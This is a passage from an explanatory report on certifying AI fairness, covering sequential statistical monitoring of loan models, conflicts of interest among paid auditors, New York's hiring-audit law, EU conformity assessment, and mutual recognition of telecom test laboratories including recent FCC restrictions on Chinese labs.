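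These figures are for detecting a gap. Detecting that an existing gap has widened by 5 points takes twice as many people per group, about 3,140 in each period, because the comparison involves four uncertain rates.

A change to the model takes far fewer records to detect, because the laboratory can run the old and new versions on the same records. The comparison then depends only on the people whose decisions changed. If an update takes approval away from 6% of reliable borrowers in a group and gives it to another 1%, the approval rate falls by 5 percentage points. The laboratory would need a little over 200 reliable borrowers from that group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, compared with 1,570 for each version if it used separate samples. It can't use this method to detect a change in the applicants, because last year's applicants and this year's are different people.

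Because of this, testing before every release costs less than it first appears to. Handling changes in the population remains the expensive part.

### Looking every month without crying wolf

A regulator that monitors a model will want to check the results often, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check. If an inspector tests a perfectly fair model on a new batch of applicants every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

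The inspector could make each test stricter than the last. One method halves the permitted false-alarm rate with every batch, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however long monitoring lasts. But by the twelfth month the permitted rate is about 1 in 80,000, and a batch would need about three and a half times as many people to detect the same gap.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a sequential test, one that allows the inspector to look after every new case and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They explain it through an imaginary sceptic who bets that the model is unfair. She starts with 1 rupee, say, and each bet concerns one person from each group. Her money then changes as follows:

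new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Y₁ − Y₂)]

Y is 1 if the model approves the person and 0 if it rejects them. The stake, λ, is the share of her money she risks. She must choose it before seeing the two decisions, but can use all the earlier ones to do so. With a stake of 0.2, her money grows by 20% when the model approves only the person from the first group, shrinks by 20% when it approves only the person from the second, and otherwise stays the same.

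If the two groups have equal approval rates, the game is fair and her expected wealth stays at 1 rupee. She therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 rupees, because a greater chance would let her make an average profit by stopping there. The inspector raises the alarm if her wealth reaches 20 rupees. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% over the whole life of the system, however often anyone checks her wealth.

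If the model is unfair, her money tends to grow. With approval rates of 50% and 40%, a stake of 0.2 would take her to 20 rupees after about 300 pairs on average. With rates of 50% and 45%, the best stake is 0.1 and she would need about 1,200 pairs. In practice she would need more, because she has to find the best stake as she goes.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with a conventional test that an inspector repeats on successive batches, using credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction for repeated looks, the conventional test raised far too many false alarms. With the halving correction, it was usually slower than betting. Betting also did better when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The gaps for the credit and insurance models were about 0.03 and 0.06. The paper gives the census model's gap as about 1.1, which is impossible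 for a difference between two rates and may be a typo for 0.11.

The method handles both retraining and changes in the population. In theory, a gap that opens after a long fair period takes about as long to detect, counting from the day it opens, as one that was there from the start. This guarantee doesn't cover a gap that opens and later closes, so a lender that treated one group badly for a single quarter might never trigger the alarm.

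A limit above zero makes detection slower. Chugg and colleagues handle such a limit by subtracting it from each bet and having the sceptic play two games, one for each direction of unfairness. The time to detection then depends on how far the gap exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.1 and a true gap of 0.12, the excess is only 0.02, and the sceptic would need roughly 9,000 pairs to detect it. At 100 pairs a month, the model could stay slightly over the limit for more than seven years.

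The burden of proof also changes. Under the strict rule used for some router tests, a product fails unless the laboratory can show that it is within the limit. The betting test starts by assuming that the model is fair, and if it raises no alarm, that means only that the evidence against the model is still too weak. On the same data, a model could lose its certificate under the strict rule but keep it indefinitely under the betting test. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring enough new evidence by a fixed date to show that the model still complies.

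*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an audit that aims to decide, with as few queries as possible, whether a deployed model is within a fairness tolerance. The auditor draws cases one at a time from a fixed pool. This suits a model that a bank can reach only over the internet, and could reveal that the model's host had changed the model. It would not reveal a change in the bank's own applicants, because the pool stays the same.

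### Missing groups and late answers

All these calculations require the inspector to know each person's group, which many employers and lenders do not record. They can ask, but some people will decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, but a bank still has to collect the data.

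Guessing people's group from their surname or district makes a system look fairer than it is. If two groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for 20% of each, a true gap of 0.15 appears as 0.09, provided the errors are unrelated to the decisions. The system would then pass a limit of 0.1. More data would make the inspector more certain of the 0.09 figure without correcting it.

Outcomes are harder still, because the true positive rate depends on who repays, and the bank may need three years to find out whether a three-year loan is repaid. If it retrains the model every month, the results will apply to a model it has since retrained 35 times. Approval rates are available the same day, but they can change even when reliable borrowers are just as likely to get a loan as before, as in the factory closure example.

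A bank does not learn whether the applicants its model rejects would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them, but this would cost the bank money and leave people with debts they could not pay. In the lending example with 1,000 applicants from group B, the model rejected 700, of whom only 60 would have repaid, so a random sample would produce nearly eleven defaults for every loan repaid. If a credit bureau had records of how rejected applicants handled loans from other banks, using them would avoid this harm, but they would not cover applicants whom every bank rejected.

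### Four ways to keep a certificate current

The costs below are for the loan model that its developer retrains monthly, over four years:

| Design | Testing needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | One full test, or four if annual | Nearly everything between tests |
| Re-test on change | 48 laboratory tests | Changes that nobody reports, and changes in applicants |
| Pre-approved changes | One longer assessment, then 48 tests by the developer | Problems the plan did not foresee, versions that pass by luck, and changes in applicants |
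| Continuous monitoring | No separate laboratory tests, but a constant supply of decisions, groups and outcomes | Small gaps, small groups and short episodes |

Re-testing after each change would make sense if the developer updates the model once a year. If that would require 48 tests, the pre-approved plan becomes more attractive, because the outside examiner approves the method once and can then check a sample of the developer's results. Both approaches depend on someone noticing the change. A hash can help detect changes to the model's files, but it can't detect changes outside the model, such as the closure of a large local employer.

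Monitoring is the only one of the four methods that follows the actual applicants, and it works best for large lenders with good records. A small employer may never collect enough cases, so a fixed expiry date and a fresh test on a larger pool of people are probably more useful protection there.

A regulator that monitors products also needs a rule for what to do after an alarm. If it monitored 1,000 fair products at a 5% lifetime false-alarm rate, it could expect up to 50 false alarms. Withdrawing certificates automatically would punish some developers of fair products for bad luck and give every developer a reason to resist monitoring. An alarm could instead prompt a laboratory test, as a suspected fault in a router does.

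## Who does the testing and who signs the certificate

When a monitoring alarm sends a loan model back to a laboratory, the model's developer may be paying that laboratory. A well-chosen metric and a large test set are no use if the laboratory lacks the skill to apply them or is reluctant to report a failure. Telecom approval addresses skill mainly through accreditation. It does less about the laboratory's wish to keep its customers, since under India's scheme the maker picks a designated laboratory and pays it directly.

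### What an accredited body is accredited for

Accreditation to measure radio power does not qualify a laboratory to measure a gap in approval rates, and nobody can accredit a fairness laboratory until someone specifies the tests it would perform. TEC could still designate a university to test loan models now, which would give the results legal effect without showing that the university is competent to do the testing.

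Companies can already get accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to develop or use AI. Agarwal and Nene note that the standard does not directly address fairness. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, describes a typical case. An accredited auditor examined the policies, risk controls and lines of responsibility at Suprema, a South Korean company whose door-entry systems recognise people by their faces or fingerprints. Lagonsin explains that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI rather than how well a product performs, and that the certificate is not regulatory approval.

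A company could hold this certificate and still sell a face reader that rejects one group more often than another. It should have a procedure for discovering the problem and someone responsible for fixing it, which is useful. But the certificate doesn't show a buyer that error rates are equal, just as inspecting a router factory's paperwork doesn't show whether its routers work.

Accreditation bodies can judge certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). To prevent conflicts of interest, the standard bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach public courses with generic content and check whether a client is ready for the certification audit. They must have insurance, or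 an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover.

None of these rules requires anyone to test a model. However, ISO/IEC allow a product certification scheme to use a management certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid repeating work. This would suit fairness certification quite well. The management audit could establish that a developer records every version and investigates complaints, and a laboratory could then measure the loan model itself.

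### Europe gave up type approval for most telecom equipment

India's compulsory scheme began in 2018, which was 18 years after the European Union stopped requiring general type approval for the same kinds of product.

Under the older European rules, a telephone or modem needed approval before anyone could connect it to the public network. Directive 1999/5/EC, which applied from April 2000, replaced this approval with a supplier's declaration for most equipment. The maker tests the product or pays someone else to, keeps a technical file, signs the declaration and applies the CE mark, without needing an authority's approval before the product goes on sale.

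The main reason was that new models were appearing faster than officials could write and update detailed approval rules. Europe had also just opened its telecom markets to competition. The old monopolies had treated a badly made telephone as a threat to their networks. The directive addressed that worry partly by requiring network operators to publish the technical details of their connections, so that any manufacturer could design for them.

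Some radio equipment still needed third-party review. A maker that followed the official European standards in full could generally declare conformity itself. If no such standard existed, or the maker had departed from it, the maker had to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated and reported to the European Commission. Directive 2014/53/EU, which now covers radio equipment, works in much the same way.

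Since August 2025, many internet-connected radio products in Europe have also had to meet cybersecurity requirements, which are hard to measure. The Commission accepted the new security standards only with restrictions, bringing back the outside examiner where the standards were too weak to settle whether a product complies. For example, a maker whose product lets users go without a password cannot rely on the standard alone and needs a notified body.

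Compliance under the declaration system was poor. When the Commission proposed the replacement directive in 2012, it reported figures from national inspectors in which roughly 30% to a little over half of equipment met the technical requirements, depending on the category. Compliance with the paperwork requirements was lower. These figures overstate noncompliance among products on sale, because inspectors tend to pick products they already suspect. They also don't establish that dropping type approval caused the poor compliance, because that would require comparable figures from before 2000.

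The European Union responded with a 2014 directive that put more duties on importers and distributors and made products easier to trace. The directive also let the Commission require makers to register products in categories with low compliance, but it did not restore type approval.

Declarations depend on later checks, which are easier for routers than for hiring systems. An inspector can buy a router anonymously and measure it. To check a hiring system, the inspector needs the employer's settings and the applicants' records and protected attributes, and has to ask the employer for most of them.

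### The AI Act relies on declarations too

The AI Act uses the same two routes. Most developers of high-risk systems use "internal control", in which they check their own quality management, technical documentation and monitoring plans against the Act, then sign a declaration. An AI system that is part of a product such as a medical device follows that product's procedure, which may involve a notified body. Of the high-risk uses on the Act's own list, only biometrics, such as remote face recognition, may need a notified body.

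| Product | Official standard followed in full | No standard, or not followed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Wired telephone (1999 directive) | Maker declares | Maker declares |
| Radio equipment (1999 directive) | Maker declares, sometimes with tests a notified body has chosen | Notified body |
| Biometric AI system | Developer may choose either route | Notified body |
| Hiring or lending system | Developer declares | Developer declares |

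The bottom row is odd because the lack of a standard is a reason to bring in an outside assessor for a radio but not for a hiring system, which its developer assesses even if the relevant standard is unfinished. Manufacturers of wired telephones could also assess their own products without a standard, but a faulty telephone is a much smaller problem than a lender that wrongly turns down reliable borrowers. The Act does let the Commission extend the notified-body route to these uses later.

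One practical argument for starting with declarations is that a compulsory outside test would have stopped sales until enough laboratories existed, which is roughly what happened in India when TEC had to issue provisional certificates. According to recital 126 of the AI Act, national authorities must check that notified bodies are independent, competent, free of conflicts of interest and adequately protected against cyberattacks. This process has been slow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment as reasons the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

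Under Article 35 of the AI Act, the Commission must give each notified body an identification number and publish an up-to-date list of the bodies and what each may assess. A search in late 2026 found no count of the bodies notified for AI. Even many such bodies would do little to help someone rejected by a hiring system, because its developer does not need a notified body to assess it.

### Who tests AI products now

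A developer that wants an outside assessment anyway has several places to go. They assess different things, and only some of them include fairness.

The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* lists algorithmic bias as one of the programme's four subjects, along with transparency, accountability and privacy. Agarwal and Nene describe the programme in one place as certifying individuals and in another as evaluating AI systems. It includes a professional certification, so a buyer should check whether the certificate belongs to the product or to somebody who works on it. Agarwal and Nene also mention CertX, which certifies AI applications directly, and a programme by the German testing company TÜV SÜD that certifies people.

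In Austria, the testing company TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz jointly own a company called TRUSTIFAI. Its press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), says the scheme assesses whether a system is good enough for a defined use. Tying the certificate to a use avoids one weakness of certifying a model on its own. The release lists robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use, but gives no fairness metric or limit and does not mention accreditation.

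TRUSTIFAI offers customers every step from a first review and a "gap analysis" to certification by TÜV Austria, one of its owners. Whether this is a conflict of interest depends on what the gap analysis contains. TRUSTIFAI can harmlessly tell a developer that it is not ready, and ISO/IEC's rules for management-system certifiers allow this. If TRUSTIFAI also told the developer how to fix the model, and TÜV Austria then judged the result, that would be much closer to what the rules forbid.

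Three Asian governments have supported testing as well, two of them through organisations with roots in telecom or digital industry policy:

- **Taiwan's** Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023. It began with language models, and fairness is one of its ten evaluation subjects.
- **South Korea's** Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which also tests telecom equipment, launched a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI in 2023. Its requirements include measures against bias in data and models.
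- **Singapore** ran a pilot in 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The aim was to learn how to test real applications, and the pilot did not issue certificates.

TTA, a telecom body that has moved into certifying AI, is the closest match to what TEC has in mind. But "includes bias" can mean that an assessor asked what the developer did about bias, rather than measured a gap on a sealed set of records and compared it with a limit.

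The universities that may run India's fairness laboratories do not depend on testing fees, which supports the argument that they would be more independent. But they may still rely on technology companies for research money and want those companies to hire their students.

The Delhi institute that is developing Nishpaksh with TEC would be an obvious candidate for one of the laboratories, but choosing it would create a subtler conflict. Its staff would be testing products with their own software, and might be slow to suspect it when a result looked odd. An outsider is more likely to look for errors like those in Nishpaksh's published figures. It would be better for one university to maintain the tool and for others to do the testing.

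Agarwal and Nene do not settle who would sign the certificate. In telecom, TEC signs, often without evaluating the laboratory's report. ISO/IEC's standard for product certifiers requires that someone who did not take part in the evaluation decide whether to certify. A small university laboratory would not meet this requirement if one professor tested the model, read the result and signed the certificate.

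### The customer pays the tester

A laboratory that fails a product may lose the customer, which can sway even a laboratory that isn't corrupt. Fairness tests involve many defensible choices, such as how to group people or which year's records to use, and a tester who wants to keep a customer can make each one slightly in the customer's favor. Radio laboratories face the same temptation, but their fixed test method leaves them fewer choices, and another laboratory can measure the same router again.

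Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, calls an audit "second-party" if the company being audited hired the firm that does it. She reserves "third-party" for independent work, mostly by journalists, academics and advocacy groups. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the hired firm could still be a third party. The labels differ because it is debatable how independent an auditor is from a client who pays it.

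Nandi gives two examples from hiring software. Critics said that an audit for Pymetrics did not adequately disclose the contract between the company and its auditors. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA and put the report under a non-disclosure agreement. The company then used a partial quotation and misleading wording to suggest that the audit had found its products free of bias. HireVue's critics objected to the customer's account of the audit, so an honest auditor would not have been enough without public access to the report.

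Voluntary certification can also hide failures. Suppose 100 developers each sell a hiring system, and 40 of the systems would fail the test. Each developer can run the test privately first, so the 40 whose systems fail will probably not apply. The scheme then issues 60 certificates, all of them deserved, and refuses no one. Buyers can still learn something about those 60 systems from their certificates. But the lack of refusals doesn't show how many systems on the market would fail, and a buyer can't tell whether an uncertified system failed a private test or was never tested.

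### What happened when New York made audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual audits of automated employment decision tools, with published results. Since July 2023 employers have also had to notify job candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The audit compares selection rates, or the rates of scoring above the median, by sex and by race, but the law sets no pass mark. The employer chooses and pays the auditor.

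For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 to see what job seekers could find, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The others may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gives the score more weight would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. TEC avoids this problem by naming the kinds of equipment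 that need approval, so whether a router needs approval doesn't depend on how much its owner relies on it.

The results employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios (a group's rate divided by the top group's) below four-fifths. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several of these auditors had customers who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then did not publish it. Withholding an audit may make financial sense for an employer, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one violation, while a published disparity could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

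*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below four-fifths. This can fit with the earlier finding, since an audit contains many ratios and one low figure is enough to count. But it shows that employers did publish some audits with low ratios. Selection probably made the published audits look better than the market, by an unknown amount.

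The poor quality of some audits is the more damaging finding. Some auditors used test data instead of real applicants, and in at least one case the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit provided no evidence about the tool. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" various standards even when it did not know the sex or race of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm reported a failure.

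Missing information affected most of the audits: 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

For example, if a tool selects 200 of 400 women and half of the men, the reported ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1. If 200 more applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the women's rate could be as low as 33% or as high as 67%, and the ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.33. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below four-fifths. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share was 28%.

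The market was also small. Three of the 11 auditors produced 56% of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and in nearly all of those cases the same auditor produced both reports. Keeping an auditor who knows the product is normal, but it makes each customer worth more to the auditor than one year's fee.

The city's inspections did not make up for any of this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. When they tested the city's complaints line,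 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the line told one caller to complain to the employer. Both write for DCI Consulting, one of the three largest auditors under the law. They report that the city said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that because of limited resources it had mainly answered complaints. The city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to find out why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about.

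The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the lists left out any employer that ignored the law altogether. The 17 potential problems were therefore found among the more cooperative employers and are not evidence of how the rest behave.

New York's experience is weak evidence against third-party testing itself, because the city had no accreditation for auditors, no pass mark, no fixed test data and very little inspection. It is better evidence that requiring an audit does not put these things in place, and that a scheme that relies on complaints will receive few from people who don't know a machine scored them.

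### Changing who chooses, who pays and who checks

The most direct remedy is to stop customers choosing their testers. There is good evidence for this from India, though it concerns pollution rather than AI. *Null Compliance* cites a 2013 study by Duflo and colleagues among its examples of false reporting by auditors. Factories in Gujarat had been choosing and paying their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories polluted less.

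Because these changes were made together, the study can't isolate the effect of random assignment. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are harder to reproduce in fairness testing. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, but a second fairness laboratory needs the same records and an agreed method before a different result would show that anyone did bad work. A regulator could still collect the fees and assign the laboratories without much technical difficulty. If it had about as many testers as New York had, it could also stop a developer from using the same one every year.

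Re-tests need penalties behind them. A laboratory loses by giving false passes if:

penalty > fees it would lose by being honest ÷ (share of passes re-tested × chance that a re-test exposes a false one)

If a customer is worth 500,000 rupees to a laboratory, the regulator re-tests 5% of passes and re-tests expose 80% of the false ones, the penalty for a false pass has to exceed 12.5 million rupees to deter the laboratory. If small test sets mean that re-tests expose only 40%, the penalty has to exceed 25 million, which could bankrupt a university laboratory. The threat of losing its designation might deter the laboratory just as well. In either case, the regulator must be able to tell a dishonest result from an unlucky one, or competent laboratories will refuse the work.

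A public register would help keep audit reports from disappearing. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding New York's audits, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. They recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish and keep them. TEC already has a portal for certified telecom products. A fairness register should also list each test when it begins, along with failures and withdrawn applications. Otherwise a developer could try several laboratories and register only a passing result. Developers will object to publishing failures, and a regulator could reasonably give them time to fix a fault first.

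Liability would put some of the cost of a bad certificate on whoever signed it. Nandi notes that financial auditors can be liable to outsiders for missing serious misstatements, and that uncertainty about AI auditors' liability may hold the profession back. ISO/IEC 42006 requires insurance only for damage from a breach of the organisation's duties under the management standard, and explicitly excludes product liability. A job applicant rejected by a wrongly certified system has no contract with the laboratory and would struggle to prove that a better test would have led to an interview. A regulator or a bank with thousands of affected customers is better placed to sue.

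The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by experts from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, identifies weak demand for certificates as one of the main obstacles. Certifiers will not train staff and develop tests without customers, who will not ask for a certificate that hardly exists. The group wants governments, and private organisations with large purchasing budgets, to create the demand. It also insists that governments decide what the certificates are for, because otherwise buyers can't compare them.

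India's government could start with systems it buys itself, such as the airport face recognition that nasscom suggested as a trial, once the standard covers images. The tender would have to specify the metric, the limit, the groups, the version and who picks the laboratory. If it asked only for "an AI certificate", a supplier could offer ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone testing the product.

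## Recognition of test results between countries

An Indian developer with a fairness certificate will probably want to sell abroad, where a buyer or regulator must decide whether to accept the Indian test. Telecom regulators have dealt with this question since the 1990s. Under "mutual recognition", countries often agree to trust each other's laboratories, but much less often to accept each other's rules.

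### One measurement, three verdicts

The hypothetical router from the earlier power test radiates 27 dBm in total and, on an 80 MHz channel, 8 dBm per MHz. A competent laboratory in any country should get nearly the same figures. Whether the router may be sold depends on the country's limits for indoor Wi-Fi in the 6 GHz band:

| | Limit on total power | Limit per MHz | Router (27 dBm, 8 dBm per MHz) |
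|---|---|---|---|
| India | 30 dBm | 11 dBm | Pass |
| United States (2020 rules) | 30 dBm | 5 dBm | Fail |
| European Union (2021 rules) | 23 dBm | 10 dBm | Fail |

If the three authorities accept the same test method and laboratory, the maker can pay for one set of measurements and compare it with all three sets of limits. Trusting the laboratory doesn't change whether the product meets the American or European limits.

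### Three levels of recognition

The *Mutual Recognition Arrangement for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* (1998) set out the first two levels for members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies. In Phase I, an importing country accepts test reports from the exporting country's laboratories. In Phase II, it also accepts certificates from the exporting country's certifiers. APEC later added the third level, an arrangement for treating technical requirements as equivalent, which it dates to October 2010.

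| Level | What the importing country accepts | Rules the product must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Foreign measurements | The importing country's |
| Certificates | A foreign certifier's decision | The importing country's |
| Equivalent requirements | Compliance with foreign rules | The exporting country's |

At the first level of recognition, the importing country publishes the regulations that products must meet. The exporting country's government designates a laboratory to test products against those regulations, and the importing country recognises the laboratory. The importing country's authority or certifier still uses the test report to decide whether to approve the product. At the second level, that decision also moves to the exporting country, where a certifier applies the importing country's limits.

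The 1998 arrangement states that joining it does not mean accepting another member's standards or treating them as equivalent. Each member keeps the power to decide how much protection its consumers need and to ban or recall equipment that appears to break its rules. The arrangement isn't legally binding unless members choose to make it so, for example by exchanging letters.

A member that doubts a foreign laboratory's competence must put its evidence in writing and give the laboratory at least 60 days to respond. If the member then decides to withdraw recognition, it must give another 60 days' notice. It normally continues to accept the laboratory's earlier reports. A fairness agreement would need a similar rule, because years of certificates might otherwise suddenly become worthless to buyers.

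The European Union and the United States signed their own agreement ten days after the date of the APEC text, which also lets bodies on one side assess products against the other side's rules. *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order by the US Federal Communications Commission, reports that 39 certifiers can approve radio equipment for the American market. Sixteen of them are abroad, including four in Germany. A German certifier can therefore issue an American approval, but it must apply the American limit of 5 dBm per MHz rather than the European limit of 10.

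A signed agreement can still fail in practice. The transatlantic agreement also covered electrical safety, but that part never worked properly because the American workplace safety agency insisted on assessing European laboratories itself.

### The accreditors' network

A government can't easily inspect every foreign laboratory that wants to send it reports, so it often relies on the laboratory's accreditor. Accreditors undergo peer evaluation, and those that pass sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable.

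Until the end of 2025 there were two such networks, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum for certifiers. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced both on 1 January 2026. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators from the new organisation, says that existing accredited results remain valid, that regulators should gradually replace references to the old networks in their rules, and that laboratories can expect to stop using the old marks by January 2029. NABCB, the Indian accreditor of certification bodies, is a signatory, according to its *News Updates April 2026* (2026).

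This network would be useful for AI because it already has a procedure for deciding whether an accreditor in Delhi is as strict as one in Berlin. However, there is nothing in fairness testing for it to recognise yet, and membership doesn't oblige any government to accept a test report, as India's own rules show.

### Which foreign laboratories India accepts

India has one mutual recognition agreement for telecom equipment, with Singapore, according to the Department of Telecommunications. DNA's *India, Singapore to ease market access for telecom products* traces it to an economic agreement the two countries signed in June 2005. India is not a member of APEC, but the agreement uses APEC's two phases, and *Mutual Recognition Arrangements*, a list by Singapore's telecom regulator, IMDA, includes India under both. In principle, Singapore's laboratories can test equipment for India, and its certifiers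 can approve it against Indian requirements.

*Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC)*, a guide by the consultant Aleph India, says that MTCTE, India's compulsory scheme, generally requires testing by a laboratory that TEC has designated or by a recognised one in a partner country. A manufacturer elsewhere usually has to send its product to a laboratory in India.

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) has made temporary exceptions for reports from laboratories whose accreditors belonged to ILAC. TEC treats these exceptions as a relaxation of the rules, and the Department of Telecommunications withdrew them for seven products in January 2022. TEC's *Acceptance of ILAC test reports under MTCTE* (2024) allowed such reports until the end of 2024 for six products, including cellular base stations and SIM cards but not Wi-Fi routers. TEC later extended the exception several times,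 and CAICT reports that the extension of December 2025 covered four kinds of product until 30 June 2026. No further extension had been found by early December.

The exception applies only to laboratories in countries that don't share a border with India, which rules out China. An accredited laboratory in Shenzhen and one in Munich may have the same equipment, follow the same method and have passed the same kind of assessment, but TEC accepts only the report from Munich. India presumably added the border condition for political or security reasons, since it can't be about measurement. The accreditors' network wasn't designed to assess such reasons.

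### Effects on trade

There is reasonable evidence that recognition increases trade. *Trade Effects of Regional Standards Liberalization*, a 2007 World Bank working paper by Silja Baller, found that countries with mutual recognition agreements were more likely to export telecom equipment and medical devices to each other, and traded more of them. *Regionalism in Standards* (2008), by Maggie Xiaoyang Chen and Aaditya Mattoo, also found that such agreements generally promote trade. But some agreements recognise only tests of goods made in member countries, and these increased trade between members at the expense of imports from outside.

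The size of these effects is uncertain because governments tend to sign agreements with countries they already trade with. The studies also cover goods that makers would otherwise have to retest against similar limits, but a second fairness test in another country can give new information about how the system treats people there. Dropping that test to save money could therefore lose evidence.

### How the United States withdrew recognition

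For several years, the FCC accepted test reports from China without a mutual recognition agreement, provided that one of three American accreditors had accredited the laboratory. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026), the FCC chairman's comments on the April order, dates this policy to 2015, when the agency stopped requiring reciprocity. More than 75% of testing then moved to countries without an agreement. Much of the world's electronics manufacturing was in China, so makers had good reason to test there once the rules allowed it.

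In May 2025 the FCC decided to stop recognising laboratories owned, controlled or directed by "prohibited entities". These include governments that the United States classes as foreign adversaries and companies on several national security lists. A stake of 10% or more counts as ownership or control. In September the FCC began proceedings against seven laboratories; the recognition of four others had already expired (FCC, 2025). By April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to get it.

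That was a small share of the system, which had 706 recognised laboratories, certifiers and accreditors in May 2025, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal, FCC Says* (2025). But the FCC then extended its policy from particular owners to whole countries. In April 2026 it offered faster reviews of some new technologies if makers used laboratories in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements, and proposed to stop recognising laboratories elsewhere. On 29 October it voted to end that recognition from December 2028, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

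*FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the affected laboratories had tested more than 82% of the devices approved in 2025. That figure covers every laboratory in China, not just those that lost recognition under the 2025 rule. Laboratories in the United States tested about 4%. If the number of new devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to do more than five times as much of this testing as they did in 2025.

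Chi (2026), in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic*, quotes Chinese experts who expect the ban to raise costs and disrupt supply chains. The article appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, which has an interest in opposing the ban, but the prediction is plausible because laboratories are scarce elsewhere. The FCC has given the industry two years to build more laboratories.

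Meanwhile, the FCC continued to remove individual laboratories. In November, it withdrew recognition from SGS-CSTC Shenzhen because the laboratory was partly state-owned (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*).

In June 2026 the FCC reported that 33 device approvals had apparently relied on identical test reports from the laboratory SLG-CPC, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed poor internal review. Better accreditation checks might have caught this fraud, but they wouldn't have addressed the FCC's objection to state ownership, because accreditors don't consider national security.

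The FCC's other concern is that laboratories see confidential details of a product, often months before it goes on sale. A laboratory that tests AI systems could see more, including the model's weights and the records of job applicants or borrowers. A government might therefore forbid companies to use a foreign laboratory even if it accepts that the laboratory measures fairness accurately.

Indian laboratories may face the same exclusion from the American testing market as Chinese ones unless India's status changes before December 2028. The FCC's April order places India among the countries without a recognition agreement, and does not list it among those with trade agreements that promise equal treatment of laboratories.

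### The same model in a different population

Countries can argue about who owns a telecom test laboratory and still agree on what its power meter should read. They may have more trouble agreeing on the result of a fairness test, because it depends on the people in the laboratory's test records.

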